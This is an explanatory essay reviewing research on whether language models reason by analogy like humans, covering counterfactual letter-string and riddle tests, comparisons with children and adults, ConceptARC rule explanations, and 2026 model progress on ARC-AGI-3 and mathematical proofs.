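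Evidence on the other side comes from Lewis's university. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested whether models represent a relation such as "opposite of" in the same way when the format of the question changes. They used seven relations, four Llama and Qwen models, and three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice. In each model, they identified the attention heads that contributed most to correct answers and the heads that responded most consistently to the same relation across formats. The top five heads of each kind did not overlap in any model.

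They then combined the output of each set of heads and added it to the model's activity as it worked on a new prompt. One prompt mixed pairs of opposites with French translations and ended with the word "salty", and Llama 3.1 70B favoured the French word. Adding the output of the answer-producing heads, recorded on open English questions about opposites, raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. But output recorded on multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because a bracket belongs to the multiple-choice format. The output of the consistent heads raised "sweet" by 49 points when recorded on open questions and by 35 when recorded on multiple-choice ones.

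So these models do hold abstract versions of the relations, but the mechanisms that mainly drive their answers are tied to the format. That would explain how a model could have a concept and still fail when a test presents it differently, though Opiełka and colleagues studied relations between words, not Lewis and Mitchell's puzzles. It also limits what the Llama3-70B result can show. Yang and colleagues found that the middle-layer heads they identified were largely the same ones that other researchers had identified as driving answers. But Yang's team changed only the words from puzzle to puzzle, not the format, and a mechanism that works with new words may not work with a new format.

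Altered tests can be very informative when researchers know a model's training data. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB rules. In some of the training data, each item appeared only as an A or only as a B, so a network could succeed by remembering each item's role. Networks trained this way on a vocabulary of 100 items did almost perfectly on new sequences of the usual kind but failed when the items swapped roles. With a much larger vocabulary, they passed both tests. Like Lewis and Mitchell, Li and Webb reason that a network that has learned the rule should be unaffected by the change. But Li and Webb chose the training data themselves, whereas outsiders can only guess what GPT-4 had seen.

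### Which representations does analogy need?

In her fellowship project at NIAS, the Netherlands Institute for Advanced Study, Lewis asks which representations a model would need in order to reason by analogy, rather than inferring its representations from its mistakes. She plans to build symbolic theories of analogy into neural networks, using three methods that make different assumptions about how to represent and combine concepts.

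Tensor Product Representations store a structure as a set of roles and the items that fill them. Adding up the vectors (lists of numbers) for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" would give the same total as for "dogs chase cats". The method avoids this by first multiplying each word's vector by one for its role:

cats ⊗ subject + chase ⊗ verb + dogs ⊗ object

Here ⊗ is the tensor product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. Ordinary networks may already do something similar. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, found that formulas of this kind closely approximate the internal representations of seven language models. By editing a representation, they could make a model that had read "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" behave as if the lawyer were the clever one. Models might therefore learn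 this kind of structure through training, without anyone building it in.

Categorical compositional distributional semantics learns the meanings of words from text and combines them according to grammar. A transitive verb, for example, acts as a function that takes the meanings of its subject and object and returns the meaning of the sentence. Logic Tensor Networks combine learning with logical rules. A network could learn from examples how true it is that one letter follows another, subject to the rule that if "n" comes right after "t", then "t" does not come right after "n".

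## What do the results say about humanlike reasoning, and do they hold for newer models?

In Lewis and Mitchell's experiments, the GPT models they tested handled several changes to the problems less well than people did, though the changes should not affect the reasoning. Lewis has sometimes described this in public as a limit on language models in general, but that broader claim no longer holds, because in 2026 AI models proved theorems that nobody had proved before. Those proofs don't settle whether the models reason as people do. In altered tests, models newer than GPT-4 and people still make mistakes in different places. But no published study appears to have rerun Lewis and Mitchell's full set of tests on the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, which work through a problem at length before answering.

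### Lewis's public statements

In Live Science's *Scientists discover major differences in how humans and AI 'think'*, Lewis said that language models are good at identifying and matching patterns, "but not at generalizing from those patterns". Lewis and Mitchell are more cautious in their journal paper, where they allow that the models may have some capacity for abstract reasoning. That fits their data better, because GPT-4 showed some generalization when unfamiliar symbols replaced the digits in the grids, losing less than two points.

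The example Lewis gave Live Science was also an odd choice, because it uses the ordinary alphabet and so isn't a counterfactual variant. If a b b c d goes to a b c d, what does i j k k l go to? Most people remove the repeated letter and answer i j k l, whereas GPT-4 tends to get such problems wrong. These mistakes show that GPT-4 was weaker than people at a familiar sort of puzzle, not that it lost accuracy when the rules changed. Lewis described the actual finding, about reordered alphabets, more accurately to the Santa Fe Institute.

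Live Science wrongly reported that the study found AI models to lack "zero-shot" learning abilities. The tests were themselves zero-shot, and GPT-4 solved most of the original grids and stories.

In a University of Amsterdam press release, Lewis said in more measured terms that the results suggest AI models "often reason less flexibly than humans". According to the release, GPT-4 struggled more than people when the wording of the story problems changed, which it presents as a sign that the model relied on surface similarity instead of causal reasoning. The paper does not go that far, because the sample of stories was too small. Some of the strong language is Lewis and Mitchell's own, since the release quotes them together as concluding that GPT models often rely on superficial patterns.

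### Testing for robustness

Developers and researchers usually report how many questions a model gets right. Lewis and Mitchell told the Santa Fe Institute that they also want tests of robustness, including shared benchmarks (agreed sets of tasks) that measure how well both people and AI systems adapt to new situations. Users could then judge how far to trust a model in conditions where it hasn't been tested.

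In her quoted remarks, Lewis gives a general reason for concern, that people increasingly use AI to make decisions and solve problems. The warnings about particular professions came from other people. The Amsterdam release calls the study a critical warning for education, law and healthcare, but doesn't attribute that sentence to anyone. Live Science's reporter added that a system with a weak grasp of analogy might not recognize how a precedent applies to a slightly different case.

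None of the experiments involved a legal, medical or classroom task, so caution in those fields is an extrapolation, though a sensible one that is fairly easy to act on. For example, a law firm could describe the same dispute to a model twice, changing the names and the order of the facts, and check whether it picks the same precedent both times.

### Children and unfamiliar alphabets

The comparison with people is stronger if it includes people who are not especially good at the task. Stevenson and colleagues gave letter-string analogies to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models from 2024. The puzzles were short, such as "If a b changes to a c, what does g h change to?" Each person attempted five puzzles in the ordinary alphabet, five in the Greek alphabet and five with an invented list of symbols, with the same five rules used in each set. Each model took about 55 versions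 of the test, with its earlier answers kept in the prompt so that it could learn during the test, as people could.

| Solver | Ordinary alphabet | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

Neither group of people's scores changed significantly from one alphabet to the next, but every model got worse at each step. GPT-4o began 23 points ahead of the children and ended 19 points behind them, so general weakness at this sort of puzzle can't explain its decline, though it might have explained the results on Lewis and Mitchell's letter strings.

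The researchers also checked whether the models could find a letter's neighbours. Claude 3.5 did this about equally well in all three alphabets, but its performance on the analogies still dropped. In another check, where each puzzle used a single rule, the models easily repeated a symbol, which doesn't require knowing the order of the symbol list. All of them had difficulty when the rule was to skip ahead two places, which may require counting, or to go back one place, which hardly does.

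Three things limit what these scores show. Stevenson and colleagues capped each answer at ten tokens (words or pieces of words), so the models couldn't work anything out in writing. On the Greek test, people saw the letters while the models saw their names, such as "alpha". And larger models did much better than smaller ones from the same company, especially on the symbols, which suggests that the gap may narrow as models improve. Based on their findings so far, Stevenson and colleagues agreed with the view that robust analogical transfer is uniquely human, but results from four models limited to ten-token answers are weak support for such a broad claim.

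Their error analysis also makes it harder to call any mistake typically human. The adults and children almost never took the example literally, which would turn g h into g c, while the models did so in 5% to 21% of their answers. But many people in Lewis and Mitchell's study had made this kind of literal error, so it is a poor test of whether a solver is humanlike. Webb, Holyoak and Lu hold the opposite view, that GPT-4's analogical reasoning resembles ours, and base it partly on errors.

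### Analogies on which models match people

Models do better on some other analogies. *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, by Musker and colleagues, compares models with people. Petersen and colleagues report that, in that study, Claude 3 matched people on a task involving the meanings of words, while GPT-4 and Llama-405B did worse. They add that this was a single experimental setup, so it doesn't establish how the models would do on a wider range of problems.

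In *Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?*, Johnson, ter Veen and colleagues (2025) found that eight models matched or beat children on verbal analogies, with some approaching adults. The results changed when the researchers controlled for association. A young child may say that dog is to doghouse as chicken is to "egg", because chickens and eggs go together. The models also relied heavily on such associations, but this didn't fully explain their lead over the children, and they made different errors.

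### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Mitchell has extended the argument beyond analogy. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an account of her 2025 NeurIPS keynote, she urges AI researchers to borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals. Those psychologists can't ask their subjects how they reached an answer, and have learned to distrust the obvious interpretation.

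Mitchell's best-known example is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when he couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans was stopping in response to tiny changes in the questioner's expression. In a less familiar example, infants in a 2007 experiment preferred a puppet that helped another one up a hill. Five years later, a second group noticed that the climbing puppet had bounced at the top only in the helping scene, and found that infants' choices depended on the bouncing. The original team challenged that result. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell thinks AI research has too little of this back-and-forth, in which each group looks for another explanation of the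 last result, although the dispute over shuffled alphabets is one exception.

Mitchell's group applied the approach to ARC, a set of puzzles about coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other and applies it to a new grid. A pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had scored 87.5% on ARC. The group gave people, o3 and two other reasoning models a simpler set called ConceptARC, and asked for the rule as well as the finished grid. When people got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. In the remaining cases, the models' rule was wrong, or it fitted the examples without capturing the intended idea. The models received the grids as numbers standing for colours, and one of Gemini's rules depended on the values of those numbers, which people never saw.

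So a score based only on finished grids would overstate how well the models had grasped the concepts. It could also understate their grasp. When Mitchell's group supplied the grids as images, the models did badly, but they sometimes stated the right rule and then failed because they misjudged the grid's size. Webb, Holyoak and Lu raised this problem of auxiliary demands against Mitchell's work with Lewis, and Mitchell now lists it among her principles for good testing.

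Her review article *On Evaluating Abstraction and Analogy in Humans and Machines* (2026) makes the same case in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*. It recommends evaluating accuracy, robustness and how a system solves its tasks.

### Riddles with the trick removed

Newer reasoning models do well on ordinary analogy questions. In *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), they scored between 83% and 91%, with Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scoring highest. By Lewis's standard, the next step is to test whether they still score this well when the questions change.

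In the most detailed recent test of that sort, *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one of the originals, the solver must explain how a cowboy can arrive in town on Friday, stay three days and leave on Friday. The answer is that his horse is called Friday. In the altered version the cowboy leaves on Monday, and the answer is simply that Monday comes three days after Friday.

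They gave both versions to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ten times each. They also recruited 100 adults, who each answered six questions on paper with no time limit.

| Solver | Real riddles | Trick removed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 67.9% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | 65.8% |

People and the models had almost the same overall scores but tended to make opposite mistakes. People tended to miss tricks in the questions, while the models tended to see tricks that weren't there, which accounted for 90.8% of the models' errors on the altered questions. All nine models did worse on the altered questions, but the size of the drop varied widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognized that a plain answer would do and scored 91% overall, while Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest drops.

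Fascendini and colleagues also tested for memorization by giving each model the first 40% of a real riddle and asking it to continue word for word. Some models could reproduce up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. The researchers could therefore link the mistakes to text the models had evidently memorized, while Lewis and Mitchell had to assume that link.

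The riddles don't test quite what Lewis's puzzles test, however, because a riddle without its trick needs different, simpler reasoning than the original. People's accuracy also changed, rising by 30 points. The experiment measures whether a solver notices that a familiar-looking question has changed. None of the models used extended reasoning. Like the GPT models in Lewis and Mitchell's study, they had to answer more or less at once, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would have caught the change if they had reasoned at length first.

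### A small network that handles new alphabets

Lewis has since helped to show that a neural network can learn to cope with new alphabets. In *Transformer See, Transformer Do*, Hellwig, Zuidema and colleagues (2026), including Lewis and Stevenson, trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on letter-string analogies. The training method, Meta-Learning for Compositionality, gives a network many small tasks that follow different rules, so that it has to infer each rule from examples.

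The networks could learn the puzzles once their training included copying exercises, which steered them towards the most informative parts of a problem. More varied training data made them better with new alphabets. A small, three-layer network then did better on new alphabets than most frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available. This is the closest to a recent rerun of the altered letter strings, and it implies that many leading models still had some trouble with them in early 2026. The comparison favoured the small network because it had trained on this kind of puzzle, while the large models are built for general use.

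Hellwig and colleagues found that suitable training was enough for transformers to overcome the difficulty GPT-4 had with shuffled alphabets, without the built-in symbolic structure that Lewis is exploring in her fellowship project. The transformer design itself is therefore unlikely to be the cause. Their result is also more exact about generalization than Lewis's remark to Live Science. The networks could apply familiar changes to unfamiliar alphabets and handle some new combinations of those changes, but they couldn't carry out a completely new kind of change.

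### What the newest models have done

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation introduced *ARC-AGI-3*, a much harder successor to the grid puzzles. It places the solver in unfamiliar environments. People could solve all of them, but frontier models scored under 1%. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79%, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

Models have advanced just as quickly in mathematics. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI announced the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). In her account of her keynote, Mitchell had quoted other researchers' warning that success on Mathematical Olympiad problems doesn't amount to expert mathematical reasoning. That was a fair point about a contest whose problems have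 known solutions, but nobody had a proof of local smoothing for the models to recall. If they found one by matching patterns in existing mathematics, then pattern matching would have to include much of what mathematicians do.

The unqualified claim that language models can't generalize is therefore wrong. In March 2026, Mitchell told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that dealing with novelty takes something like a model of the world, with analogy as part of it, and that she didn't think language models had that capacity yet. Her view has become harder to hold because most of the year's progress on ARC-AGI-3 has come since then.

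Newer models are less likely to undermine the position she took in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (August 2026). In a conversation that also covered AI's recent breakthroughs in mathematics, she argued that AI is an "alien intelligence" that works by nonhuman means, and that we lack good ways to measure it. A proof is correct no matter how it was found, so checking it can't show whether the reasoning behind it was humanlike. A score on ARC-AGI-3 can't show this either. On ConceptARC, models and people often produced the same grid using different rules, and on the riddles they had nearly the same average score but failed on different questions.

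A model can also reason differently from people without reasoning worse. Hardly anyone could have proved local smoothing, and the models easily beat people on the real riddles. To find out whether a model such as Fable 5.2 reasons like people, researchers would have to give it and a group of people the same altered problems, let it think for as long as it normally does, and compare which changes lead each to make mistakes. Shuffled alphabets may no longer suit this test, since GPT-4 could already solve many of those problems once it could run code.
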